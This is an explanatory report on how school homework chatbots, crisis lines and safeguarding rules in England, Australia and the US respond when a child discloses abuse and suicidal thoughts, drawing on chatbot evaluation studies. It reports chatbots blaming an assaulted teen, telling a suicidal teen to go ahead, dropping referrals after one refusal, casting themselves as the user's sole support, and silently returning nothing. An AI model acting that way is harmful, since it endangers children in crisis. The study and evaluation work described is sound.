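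The possibility of a police visit may stop people from calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults, 41% worried that 988 would send law enforcement. An unwanted visit can do serious harm, and Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent. Some services already work that way. The Samaritans NYC hotline has no caller ID and takes no action unless the caller agrees. A service that promises this may hear from people who would never call 988, but it can't send an ambulance to a caller who passes out before giving an address.

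### Evidence that crisis lines help

People generally feel better by the end of a call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, a research review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines. All nine reported less suicidal distress after the call, though they measured it in different ways. Spunout counts 90% of suicide-related conversations on its text line, Text About It, as safely de-escalated, and 86.8% of texters surveyed felt that the volunteer was genuinely concerned about them. These figures are limited because the service judged its own conversations and only some texters chose to fill in the survey.

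This research rarely includes a comparison group, so it usually can't separate the effect of the call from the passing of time. People tend to call at their worst moment, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later even if nobody had answered. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that followed callers for longer, from about a week to four years. Most had no comparison group, only one was a randomised trial, and only one studied adolescents alone.

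Follow-up calls are easier to test because nobody has to be denied the first conversation. The results are mixed, and the best-known trials involved hospital patients. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, a review, describes a French study of 605 patients who had left emergency care. Some received phone calls one month and three months later, while the others received the usual treatment. Over 13 months, the two groups did not differ significantly in repeat suicide attempts. One trial of follow-up by postcard also found no difference in repeat attempts, but another, in Iran, found fewer attempts and fewer suicidal thoughts. Helpline callers might respond differently, particularly if the call comes the next day rather than a month later.

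The most encouraging result comes from a study cited in *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF. The study found that suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower after the 988 crisis line launched than researchers would have expected without it. That would be a large effect, but the comparison is with a forecast, and many states expanded their mobile crisis teams and other emergency mental health services in the same years, so the whole difference can't be attributed to 988. The age range also leaves out 13-year-olds.

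The evidence supports sending a distressed child to a crisis line, mainly because callers consistently report relief and nothing in these reviews suggests that the calls make people worse. The evidence is too limited to show how many lives the lines save or which part of the conversation helps.

### When nobody answers

The US crisis line 988 doesn't answer every call. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the share of calls answered rose from about 83% to about 90% between July 2022 and September 2025. In that last month, roughly 46,000 of some 460,000 calls still went unanswered. Some of those callers had changed their minds or lost the connection, and the figures don't show how many gave up because of the wait. Answer rates also varied by state, from about 57% to 100%.

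Texts and chats have been less dependable than calls, which is a problem for a child who is afraid of being overheard. The average monthly wait for a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds throughout the period, while the average for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. In the worst month, 988 answered about 70% of chats. Written conversations last longer, so counsellors take longer to become free, and some states don't staff local text and chat services around the clock.

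If a local centre hasn't answered a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the network passes it to a national backup centre. The backup counsellors speak only English, so a child who asks for help in Spanish stays in the queue however long it takes. They also know less about services near the caller.

More staff would shorten the waits, but centres struggle to find them. About three quarters reported shortages in a 2025 survey that KFF cites. 988 also closed its dedicated line for LGBTQ+ youth in July 2025. The line had handled nearly 70,000 contacts in June, its last full month. Congress has since provided money to restore specialised support, which officials were still working on in March 2026.

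Demand is heaviest when schools and clinics are closed. At Text About It, 44% of conversations took place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., and 86% of texters reached someone in under five minutes.

Helplines sometimes block people too. Samaritans limits callers who ring 100 times or spend 20 hours on the phone within 30 days, so that others can get through. But these callers hear a recorded message asking them to contact a support team, which calls back to discuss why they need the service so often and whether a support plan would help. Even people blocked for abusing volunteers are told how to discuss the decision, which is more explanation than a child gets when a homework tool returns an error.

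### What a chatbot can copy

Software could do several of these jobs reasonably well. Before a child confides in it, a chatbot can explain what stays private and what doesn't, as Childline does. It can ask 988's two questions, help her write down a safety plan, and save what she has said so she doesn't have to repeat it. A program can also put the most urgent conversations at the top of a human's list and send them to a backup if nobody responds within a few minutes.

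But asking the questions creates a responsibility to act on the answers. Counsellors ask callers whether they have harmed themselves today because a yes may call for immediate action. A homework company that programs its chatbot to ask the girl this at 10 p.m. on a Saturday needs to decide beforehand who will deal with her answer.

Other parts of the work need a trained person on duty. Even trained counsellors, who can ask a supervisor, disagree about who is at imminent risk. A counsellor also has to decide whether to override a child's wishes, persuade police in another town to visit, and keep trying until they know that she is safe. If the adult who answers the door is the one hurting her, the counsellor has to make sure the officers know before they knock.

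## What must a school do when a pupil confides in its software?

If a 13-year-old tells a teacher in England that an adult at home is hurting her, government guidance tells the teacher to pass the report on, so the teacher can't let her decide whether anyone else finds out, as Childline can. If she tells a homework chatbot on a Saturday night, what happens to her message depends on the people who bought the chatbot, set it up and receive its alerts, because the chatbot is not a member of staff.

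### What school staff in England should do

The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), usually called KCSIE, is statutory guidance, so schools and colleges in England must have regard to it. The Department uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice that schools follow unless they have a good reason not to. Most of KCSIE's instructions about disclosures use "should". The 2026 edition came into force on 1 September, and all staff must read Part one in full, according to the guidance's official web page, the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015). That includes the IT technician, who may be the first to see a chatbot's alerts.

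If the girl tells her maths teacher on Monday what she typed on Saturday, the teacher should reassure her that the school takes her seriously and will support her and keep her safe. According to the Department, nobody should make her feel ashamed of reporting abuse or let her think she is "creating a problem". A chatbot notice to rephrase her message would not meet that standard.

The teacher should also "never promise a child that they will not tell anyone" about abuse, because keeping the secret may not be in the child's interests. The teacher should involve only people who need to know, mainly the designated safeguarding lead, who is the staff member responsible for acting on child protection concerns. The teacher should speak to the lead or a deputy immediately. If neither is available, the teacher should not wait, and should consider going to a senior colleague or asking the local council's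 children's social care service for advice.

The safeguarding lead can arrange support in school, start an assessment of what help the family needs, or refer the girl to social care. If she is being harmed or is likely to be, the school should refer her immediately, and a social worker should decide the next steps within one working day. The lead may also tell her parents, but only after considering whether this would put her at additional risk.

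Staff need to respond separately to her statement that she does not want to be alive. If they think she is in danger, they should call 999 or arrange for a parent or another suitable person to take her to A&E. For urgent mental health needs that aren't emergencies, they can call NHS 111.

### When no member of staff sees the message

All these steps start with someone having a concern. If the chatbot blocks the girl's message and nobody at the school sees it, no teacher has ignored her. The governing body is responsible for preventing that, and should make sure the school has suitable filtering and monitoring. According to the online safety chapter of the Department for Education's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), schools should block harmful material "without unreasonably impacting teaching and learning". They also need "effective monitoring strategies" suited to the risks their pupils face.

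The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring*, a more detailed standard for schools, distinguishes filtering, which stops users from reaching content, from monitoring, which tracks what they do and produces reports or alerts but blocks nothing. By these definitions, a silent block is filtering without monitoring.

Schools should have both filtering and monitoring. Monitoring should produce reports at least weekly, and immediately for any high-risk incident, and the safeguarding lead should respond to any concerns in them. Filtering should also work on school devices that pupils take home, and IT staff should check that monitoring works off-site. If the girl's chatbot blocks her message and no other system alerts anyone, the school has fallen short of the standard even though no individual did anything wrong.

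A report sent immediately can still go unread outside school hours. KCSIE says the safeguarding lead or a deputy "should always be available" to discuss concerns, but earlier editions explained that this meant during school hours in term time. Schools made their own arrangements for other times, and many leads are also teachers who have weekends off.

The 2026 edition makes it harder for a school to neglect a system once it is installed. A senior leader should review filtering and monitoring at least once every academic year, with help from the safeguarding lead and IT staff, and the school should record its checks. The online safety charity SWGfL calls these steps requirements in *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), although the Department's word is "should". The recorded checks test whether filtering works on each device. A school could usefully add its own check by typing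 a test disclosure from a pupil account on a Saturday night and noting when the safeguarding lead finds out.

### What the government expects of AI products

KCSIE contains little about chatbots. The 2026 edition includes AI applications that simulate harmful contact in its list of online risks to children, but it refers schools to other documents for the details. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026) reports that 35% of those who answered thought the references in the draft gave enough clarity about managing AI risks, 23% disagreed, and the rest had no opinion or chose "not applicable". Some respondents worried about AI replacing pastoral support, and some wanted clearer safeguarding expectations in KCSIE itself, but the Department kept the references.

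The most relevant of these documents is the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for companies that supply schools. In January 2026, the Department added sections on mental health and emotional development. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, said at the time that high-profile cases had alerted the world to a possible link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm, as Chantler-Hicks reported in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*.

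If the girl's homework chatbot met the standards, her message would lead to roughly this:

1. The chatbot detects her distress. The signs it should look for include mentions of suicide or self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", a spike in night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session.
2. If it blocks anything, it tells her immediately and explains why in language suited to her age.
3. It directs her to support, which must always include human help.
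4. It alerts the safeguarding lead, whose contact details the school had to enter and confirm before it could start using the product.

The response should come in tiers. The Department's two examples are "soft signposting" to suitable resources and a safeguarding flag to the lead. Her message clearly warrants both. But suppliers have to decide for themselves how to respond when a pupil writes for the third night running that she can't sleep. They also have to agree a timescale for urgent alerts with each school, because the Department sets no maximum. The Department doesn't say what the product should do if nobody acknowledges the alert, whereas a 988 centre has to check that the help it requested arrived.

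These standards still require far more of a developer than passing on Microsoft's raw error message. The Department for Education also expects products to moderate content in multiple languages and to take the whole conversation into account. A supplier that relied only on Microsoft's standard filter would probably meet neither expectation, because the filter checks each message separately and has had limited testing across languages.

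How the supplier labels an alert also matters. Products should notify the school both when a pupil looks for harmful content and when a pupil discloses a problem. If one classifier score triggers both alerts, the safeguarding lead might see "attempted access: self-harm" beside the girl's name and think she had broken the rules. Including her words in the alert would prevent this. However, the Department wants routine data for teachers to show how much personal information pupils share without directly revealing what they wrote. A sensible supplier would keep the text out of the teachers' dashboard but send it to the safeguarding lead in an urgent alert. The standards don't spell this out, but they permit it, since authorised staff may have the information they need for safeguarding.

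### Where the standards conflict

Products must detect when a pupil is in distress, but they must not ask about it. Suppliers should avoid drawing pupils into conversations about emotionally sensitive topics, and a product's prompts "should not elicit personal or affective disclosures". Phillipson explained that AI which imitates people can encourage "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. That is a reasonable worry about a product that asks a lonely pupil every evening how she is feeling when no human reads her answers.

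The rule is harder to defend once she has disclosed something. A crisis counsellor would ask the girl within minutes whether she had hurt herself that day. Staff in England should show "professional curiosity", because children may not know how to tell anyone about abuse. A chatbot that follows the standards strictly would respond to her first message without asking whether the adult is in the house. A supplier could argue that one question about her immediate safety is part of a tiered response, but neither of the Department's examples includes such a question.

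For most homework products, the strict reading is probably safer, since nobody is ready to act on a pupil's answer. It makes less sense for products with trained staff on duty, but the Department makes no exception for those products.

The rules on session limits create a sharper conflict. The Department says products should have a hard time limit that pupils can't bypass. At the limit, the system should end the session and block further use until a teacher or administrator resets it. But the Department also lists reluctance to end sessions among the patterns that may indicate concern, and repeated refusal to end them as a sign of distress. If the girl keeps writing at 10 p.m. on Saturday because she is afraid to stop, a system that follows these rules would lock her out for behaviour that is a reason to get her help. No teacher is there to override the limit, which they can do if they record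 a reason.

Hard limits have a purpose. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a limit also makes a pupil less likely to become dependent on a chatbot. But the Department gives no instruction for when a limit cuts off a pupil whose messages have already raised concern. Its suggested wording for the screen, "Stop for now" with a reminder about healthy use, would read to the girl like a telling-off.

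A supplier can obey both rules if its product sends the safeguarding flag as soon as it detects distress and still ends the session at the limit. The locked screen then shows a crisis service that is open at that hour and whether the school has received an alert.

Under the Department's rules on tone, products should use "non-validating and non-pathologising" language and avoid sentences beginning with "I", which might make them seem human. The Department presumably wants to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a pupil that her life is hopeless or telling her that she has depression. But a cautious developer could take "non-validating" to rule out any warmth, while KCSIE tells staff to reassure a child who reports abuse. The following notice would probably satisfy both documents: "This tool can't help with what you wrote, but you did nothing wrong by writing it. Your school's safeguarding lead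 will get a copy. Childline is open now." It validates her decision to tell someone without agreeing with anything she believes about herself, and it doesn't promise secrecy.

The standards also list family among the forms of human help a product can suggest. In this girl's case, that suggestion could send her to the person who is hurting her.

### Whether suppliers have to comply

Suppliers have no legal duty to meet the standards as a whole, though some items restate laws they must follow, such as data protection law. Chantler-Hicks describes the standards as non-statutory. In a ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, the government said it "continues to encourage industry" to comply. The children's digital rights charity 5Rights criticised that approach in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, after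 ministers rejected calls for clear standards for classroom technology during a debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill.

KCSIE doesn't bind suppliers either. It applies to them only through their contracts with schools, according to Eduverse's *England — Keeping children safe in education 2026 (online safety chapter)*, a compliance guide written from a technology supplier's point of view. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, checks whether schools follow the guidance.

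A school has the most influence before it signs the software contract. It can write the relevant standards into the contract, replacing "an agreed timescale" with a specific number of minutes, and ask to see the exact notice a pupil gets after a message is blocked. Small primary schools may find it hard to negotiate with a large company, but a council or a trust that runs dozens of schools can do it for them.

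The rules may become firmer. In November 2026, the government opened a consultation on certifying educational technology and AI products, which runs until 4 February 2027. The UK Safer Internet Centre welcomed the idea in *DfE Launches Consultation into Certification Scheme for EdTech and AI Products* (2026), partly because it has long argued for independent certification. According to Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026), the Department for Education plans to run the scheme itself and could make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. A certificate could confirm that a product sends an alert when a child discloses abuse, but it would still be up to the school whether anyone reads the alert at the weekend.

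### The same message in two Australian states

Two Australian states operate their own school chatbots, so the same body runs the software and the schools. That avoids the problem of unenforceable standards, but children there still have to wait for someone to read an alert.

South Australia built EdChat with Microsoft and began offering it to secondary pupils in late 2025. The South Australian Department for Education's public description, *EdChat*, says the tool supports learning and is not meant to help with wellbeing. An external review of the trials, which involved more than 10,000 pupils, found that 94% of their interactions related to school subjects, but the other 6% could have been about anything, including abuse.

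If the 13-year-old typed her Saturday message into EdChat, its filter would probably block it because she wrote about not wanting to be alive. Her school "may receive a notification" through the system it already uses for internet filtering. By default, the notice goes to the principal, who can delegate this to someone such as a wellbeing leader. Outside school hours, the school may not hear until the next school day, and the department does not monitor EdChat in real time. Even if everything works, the principal might not see her message until about 8.30 on Monday morning, more than 34 hours after she sent it. If she wrote on the first Saturday of the summer holidays, she might wait weeks.

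The department deserves credit for publishing these details, since many companies don't. But it doesn't mention notifying the pupil, so she may spend the weekend not knowing whether anyone has seen what she wrote.

EdChat notifies schools only when its filters trigger, so a school receives no notice of messages the filters miss. If EdChat's filter resembles Microsoft's standard one, a message that described only the violence at home would probably pass. The language model might give a kind and sensible answer, but the school would not be told. Microsoft's annotations also cover text that the filter lets through, so they could be used to alert a school without blocking the message.

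New South Wales offers NSWEduChat to pupils from year 5, when most are 10 or 11, to year 12. In a notice to parents updated in September 2025, the NSW Department of Education says the tool records every conversation and teachers may be able to review them. If the content filter detects a concern about self-harm, it may pass the disclosure to the school, where staff will know who wrote it. If staff judge that there is a significant risk to the child's safety or wellbeing, the department must report it to the state's Department of Communities and Justice, which handles child protection. The education department expects this to happen only in "very rare circumstances".

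The girl's message could therefore reach child protection officers without her having to tell anyone again, if the filter catches it and a member of staff judges it serious. The notice mentions only self-harm as a trigger, so a child who wrote only about abuse might depend on a teacher happening to read the conversation.

| | EdChat | NSWEduChat | A product that meets England's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
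| What triggers an alert | A block by the content filter | A self-harm concern found by the content filter | Disclosures, patterns of distress and blocked content |
| Who receives it | The principal, by default | School staff | The designated safeguarding lead |
| When it arrives | Possibly the next school day, if sent out of hours | No time given to parents | Within a time agreed with the school |
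| What the pupil should see | Not described | Not described | The reason for any block, and where to get help |

England's standards offer the girl the most, but suppliers can ignore them. The Australian departments promise less, but they describe tools that their own schools use. Teachers in both states also have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, so a principal who learns from an EdChat notice that an adult is hurting a pupil can't treat it as an IT matter.

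### Mandated reporting in the United States

US law relies more on the individual teacher. Every state requires certain professionals, called mandated reporters, to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and almost all include teachers. They need only a reasonable suspicion, because investigating is the authorities' job. Failing to report is usually a crime, typically a misdemeanour, but the law protects teachers who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

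In England, a teacher normally goes to the safeguarding lead, who decides what happens next. In many US states, teachers must report to the authorities themselves, even if they have told the principal. California, for example, requires a teacher to phone the police or the county's child welfare agency as soon as practically possible and to send a written report within 36 hours.

Mandated reporting covers abuse and neglect, so it would apply to only half of the girl's message. A teacher who read it would have to report that an adult was hurting her. Her wish not to be alive would not normally require a report to child protection by itself. However, many states require schools to have suicide prevention policies, and staff who did nothing could face other legal consequences.

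A company that supplies a homework chatbot generally isn't a mandated reporter. Most states list occupations such as teaching, medicine, social work and childcare, and running a chatbot isn't among them. California's list includes commercial computer technicians, but they must report sexual images of children they come across at work, not conversations. The chatbot can't be a reporter either, because these laws place the duty on people.

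Roughly a third of states, including New Jersey, go further and require anyone who suspects abuse to report it. In those states, an employee of the homework company who read the girl's message would probably have to call the authorities. If the company's classifier scored the message but no employee read it, it is unclear whether anyone suspected abuse. Licensed counsellors whom a company hires to answer pupils are usually mandated reporters wherever they work.

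The same reasoning applies to an alert nobody opens. A teacher's duty generally begins when the teacher knows something that would make a reasonable person suspect abuse. If an email sits unread over the weekend, the duty doesn't begin until the teacher reads it on Monday morning.

This gives school districts an awkward incentive to limit alerts, since staff who receive fewer have fewer legal duties. But a district also takes a legal risk if it buys an alert system and assigns nobody to read the alerts. If a child comes to harm, her family's lawyers can ask why nobody read the warning, and the system's log will show when it arrived. The family's chance of winning would depend on the state, because many states limit lawsuits against public schools. A district can reduce both the danger to pupils and its legal risk by naming one person to read alerts at weekends and a second to receive any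 that the first has not opened within an hour.

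## Is a phone number enough?

Even if nobody at the school reads alerts until Monday, the homework chatbot can give the girl a crisis line number. This is the cheapest help a company can add, because it doesn't need its own staff to provide it. Current language models almost always give a number when a user says plainly that she is thinking about suicide. Their responses vary much more when she turns it down. Many people who see a number never use it.

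### What chatbots do after a refusal

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In each conversation, the simulated user first disclosed a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The script contained ten refusals and sent the next one only if the chatbot was still recommending help, so the number of refusals sent measures how long each chatbot continued to recommend it. Finally, the user changed the subject to medieval history to test whether the chatbot would bring up outside help again.

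All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific service, and 73% of first replies also asked whether the user was safe.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending help after the first refusal. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 continued through 0.01 refusals and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94 of a possible ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal.

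These five examples show that a low count doesn't mean a chatbot ignored the danger. The first three columns give the share of replies after a refusal, and the last gives the share of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
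| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 89.5% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 78.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model (OpenAI) | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending outside help almost at once, but it asked about the user's safety in every reply and usually recommended help again later. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help throughout but rarely asked whether the user was safe. A crisis counsellor would do both, and GPT-5.6 Sol came closest. In about 95% of its replies, it also told the user to move away from anything they could use to hurt themselves. A teenager who changed the subject while using ChatGPT's default model, which free users get, would usually hear no more about outside help.

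The seriousness of the disclosure had only a small effect on how the chatbots responded. They kept going for 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when the user passively wished to be dead. Seriousness made more difference after the change of subject, when the chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of the most serious conversations and 40% of the least serious.

Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from doing so. That figure slightly understates how much attention the chatbots paid to obstacles, because some replies guessed at one and addressed it, for example by mentioning that a service was free and confidential. But a guess can easily be wrong. Knowing that the call is free doesn't help the girl if she is afraid that someone in the next room will hear her.

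Chatbots that gave up on the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When one user declined a crisis line, Claude Opus 5 answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This finding is less certain than the others because the language model that coded the replies identified such statements more than twice as often as one of the models used to check its coding.

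Nepal and colleagues tested five of the chatbots in two consecutive versions, and in each case the newer version stopped referring the user to help after fewer refusals. The change was large only for OpenAI's two models, which persisted through about half as many refusals as their predecessors. The study can't show why. OpenAI may have wanted its models to nag less, and some people find repeated referrals frustrating. Nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so the newer versions aren't necessarily worse. But a school can't assume an update has made a product safer.

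The simulated user had no age or history and declined in the same words whatever the chatbot wrote. A real 13-year-old might explain herself, change her mind or stop replying. The researchers also sent their messages straight to the models, without the hidden instructions (system prompts) that companies usually add. A homework tool told to discuss only schoolwork could behave differently, and if its filter blocks the girl's message, the model can't refer her. The 99.7% figure therefore describes the models, and a school would have to test the product it buys.

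### A stricter test

Another study from October 2026 seems to contradict this one. In *DistressBench*, a study for the AI company Scale AI, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for connecting the user with help. In a report for TIME, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) wrote that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources, which overstates the evidence.

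For DistressBench, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own checklist, with about ten items on average, and the clinicians gave every item a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the combined weight of the items it meets, as a percentage of the checklist's total weight. Three language models mark the replies, and they agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%.

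The 35.3% figure counts any missed item about resources, such as the particular crisis service a scenario called for. Rein and colleagues looked closely at 200 of the conversations with a missed item. The model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It had offered no route in the remaining 5.5%. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised a crisis, which is close to what Nepal and colleagues found.

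Much of the remaining difference comes from how the studies were designed. Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact another person, even a passing mention of 988, and their simulated user stated the problem outright. Some of the people in DistressBench only hint at the problem, and others have psychosis or an eating disorder, or have recently attempted suicide. Rein and colleagues also graded only the last reply in each conversation, so a model got no credit for giving a crisis line two messages earlier. That is a little harsh, because a user can scroll up, though someone in a crisis may not think to.

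DistressBench is more informative about the rest of the reply. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those for de-escalation, or calming the crisis. When the researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had missed, the models could usually tell that it did, but still tended to prefer their own. Sometimes they argued that leaving the step out was right. Rein and colleagues think clinicians should settle that disagreement.

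High scores also need careful interpretation, because longer replies have more chances to meet a scoring item. The top-scoring model's typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the usual length. A frightened 13-year-old might not read it all, so the crisis line would have to come near the beginning.

Scores barely differed by age, averaging 0.707 for users under 18 and 0.710 for adults. But the checklists for young users don't test whether the recommended help is suitable for a child, so the scores can't show whether a model would tell an abused girl to confide in the person who is hurting her.

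The study also recorded something very close to a silent block, with one model returning no text in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute the silences to a safety filter that reacts to the wrong signal. DistressBench scores an empty reply as zero, while a test that only checks whether the model avoided harmful content would have passed it.

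### Simulated teenagers and companion chatbots

Neither of those studies tested companion chatbots, for which the main evidence is older. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested 15 companion chatbots and ten general assistants in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025). One of the researchers had three conversations with every chatbot, posing as a teenager dealing with suicidal thoughts in one, sexual assault in another and drug use in the third. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from.

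General assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 22 of 30 conversations (73.3%), and companion chatbots did so in 5 of 45 (11.1%). The assistants recognised in 90% of conversations that the teenager needed more help than a chatbot could give, compared with 40% for the companions. Some companion replies were much worse than leaving out a phone number. According to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, one suggested that a teenager who described a sexual assault might have attracted the attention, and another told a suicidal teenager to go ahead.

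The 73.3% for general assistants is well below the near-perfect rate of September 2026. Models have probably improved, but the comparison is loose because two of the three teenagers had a problem other than suicide, and Brewster and colleagues counted only referrals to specific resources. They finished their analysis in July 2025. Character.AI, one of the companion services they tested, has since closed open-ended chat to under-18s. Nine of the 15 companion services already set a minimum age of 18, but a service could count as checking ages just by asking for a date of birth.

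Brewster told Science News that the study did not compare the chatbots with clinicians, which makes it hard to judge their overall quality. The gap between the two kinds of chatbot is still large enough to matter. A teenager is more likely to have built a relationship with a companion chatbot, which in 2025 was much less likely to direct her to anyone else.

### How many people use the number

Social media companies have shown crisis lines automatically for years, usually when someone searches for or posts about suicide. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that little research had examined whether young people use them. Nepal and colleagues cite a trial of search advertisements as evidence that only a minority of people who search online about suicide call a crisis line.

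The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, runs an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month, and 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Some of the others may call later, which the website can't detect.

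A study of Koko, an online service where people helped one another with stressful problems, gives a higher estimate. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, followed 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. Koko didn't ask users their age, but in a separate survey its users were 18 on average. All of the users in the study saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem, and about half got nothing further. Of those in that half who answered a follow-up message, typically about 11 hours later, 39.8% said they had used one of the services.

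Most people didn't answer. If none of them used a service, the rate falls to 16.1%, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two figures or even above them. Either way, a list of crisis services is worth showing. But these people had chosen a mental health app, and a pupil who confides in a homework tool hasn't sought help in the same way.

In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults*, a survey, 72.6% of respondents who had been through a crisis in the past year sought help. Of those who sought it, 17.5% contacted the 988 crisis line, more than half went to a health care provider, and about 40% went to family or friends. A chatbot that offers only a hotline leaves out the people adults turn to more often, and teenagers probably have similar preferences.

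People often don't follow a trained human's recommendation either. In one study in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, researchers interviewed people who had phoned a US crisis line. Of the suicidal or crisis callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care, 44% used it. Some of the others didn't because of cost, practical difficulties or their attitudes to treatment. A chatbot that gives only a single line of text is unlikely to do better.

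### Why people at high risk refuse help

Psychologists use the term *help negation* for the tendency of people with suicidal thoughts to refuse or avoid help. Those with the most severe symptoms are often the least willing to seek it. One explanation is that suicidal thinking makes it harder to solve problems, so avoiding a difficult conversation can seem like the best choice. A person may also believe their thoughts are too frightening to tell anyone. Among the Koko users who said they were unlikely to contact a service, 31% gave that reason.

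This means a chatbot should be prepared for a "no", and a refusal doesn't mean the danger has passed. If the company considers its duty done at the first refusal, it may give up soonest on the people who most need someone to persist.

Not every study finds this pattern. In the Koko trial, people with suicidal thoughts or a high risk level were no less likely than others to say they would use a crisis service. In a trial on the Dutch helpline's website, the severity of suicidal thoughts didn't predict who clicked the link to contact it. But the people in both studies were already in difficulty and had come to a place that offered help, so the studies may have missed the most reluctant people. Help negation is a tendency in groups, so a chatbot can't use it to work out why a particular girl said no.

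### Two ways to answer a refusal

Suppose the girl's chatbot is allowed to answer her on Saturday night. It says it is sorry she is going through this and gives her Childline's number. She writes that she doesn't want to talk to anyone else. The chatbot says it is worried about her and that Childline is free, and repeats the number. She writes "no". It gives her the number a third time, and she closes the laptop. By Nepal and colleagues' measure, the chatbot has persisted through two refusals, but she still hasn't said why she won't call.

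In another version, the chatbot answers her first refusal by asking, "What makes it hard to contact them tonight?" She writes that he is downstairs and would hear her. Because he could overhear a phone call, the chatbot explains that she can write to Childline online, and that she should call 999 if she is in immediate danger. It asks whether she trusts an adult outside the house, and it doesn't promise that nobody will find out.

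The second exchange borrows from gatekeeper training, which teaches people such as school staff to ask about suicide, persuade someone at risk to accept help and connect them to it. Nepal and colleagues suggest this training as a model for chatbots because it includes working through whatever makes someone reluctant. They found no chatbot that did this consistently while also persisting, checking on safety and being clear about its limits.

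### Trials of asking about obstacles

The best evidence for the second approach comes from the other half of the Koko trial. After showing those users the list of services, Koko asked how likely they were to use it. Only 21.8% said "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common obstacles, and tapping one brought up a reply of two or three sentences. The most common choices were "I just want to chat" (53.1%) and "Don't want police called" (42.5%).

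For people worried about the police, Koko explained that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. A company copying the menu today would need to word this more carefully, because at 988 centres that figure is true only when emergency services are sent without the caller's agreement.

At the follow-up, 48.9% of this group had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list. That is a relative increase of 23%, with a plausible range of 3% to 46%. About 11 people would have to go through the exercise for one more person to use a service. If none of the people who didn't reply had used a service, the rates would drop to 20.5% and 16.1%, and the number would rise to about 23, which would still be worthwhile for a few sentences of text.

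There are reasons for caution. Only 41% of users answered the follow-up, and Jaroszewski and colleagues relied on those users' own accounts of what they had done. One of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko. It is also unclear which part of the exercise worked, since people who explored more obstacles were no more likely to use a service. Being asked "how likely are you to try these?" may have been enough to make some people reconsider.

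Van der Burgt and colleagues tried a similar exercise on the Dutch website in 2022 and got a less encouraging result. They recruited people aged 16 and over who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. Nearly half of those who finished were aged 16 to 24. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. One group then received a message about that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other received general advice.

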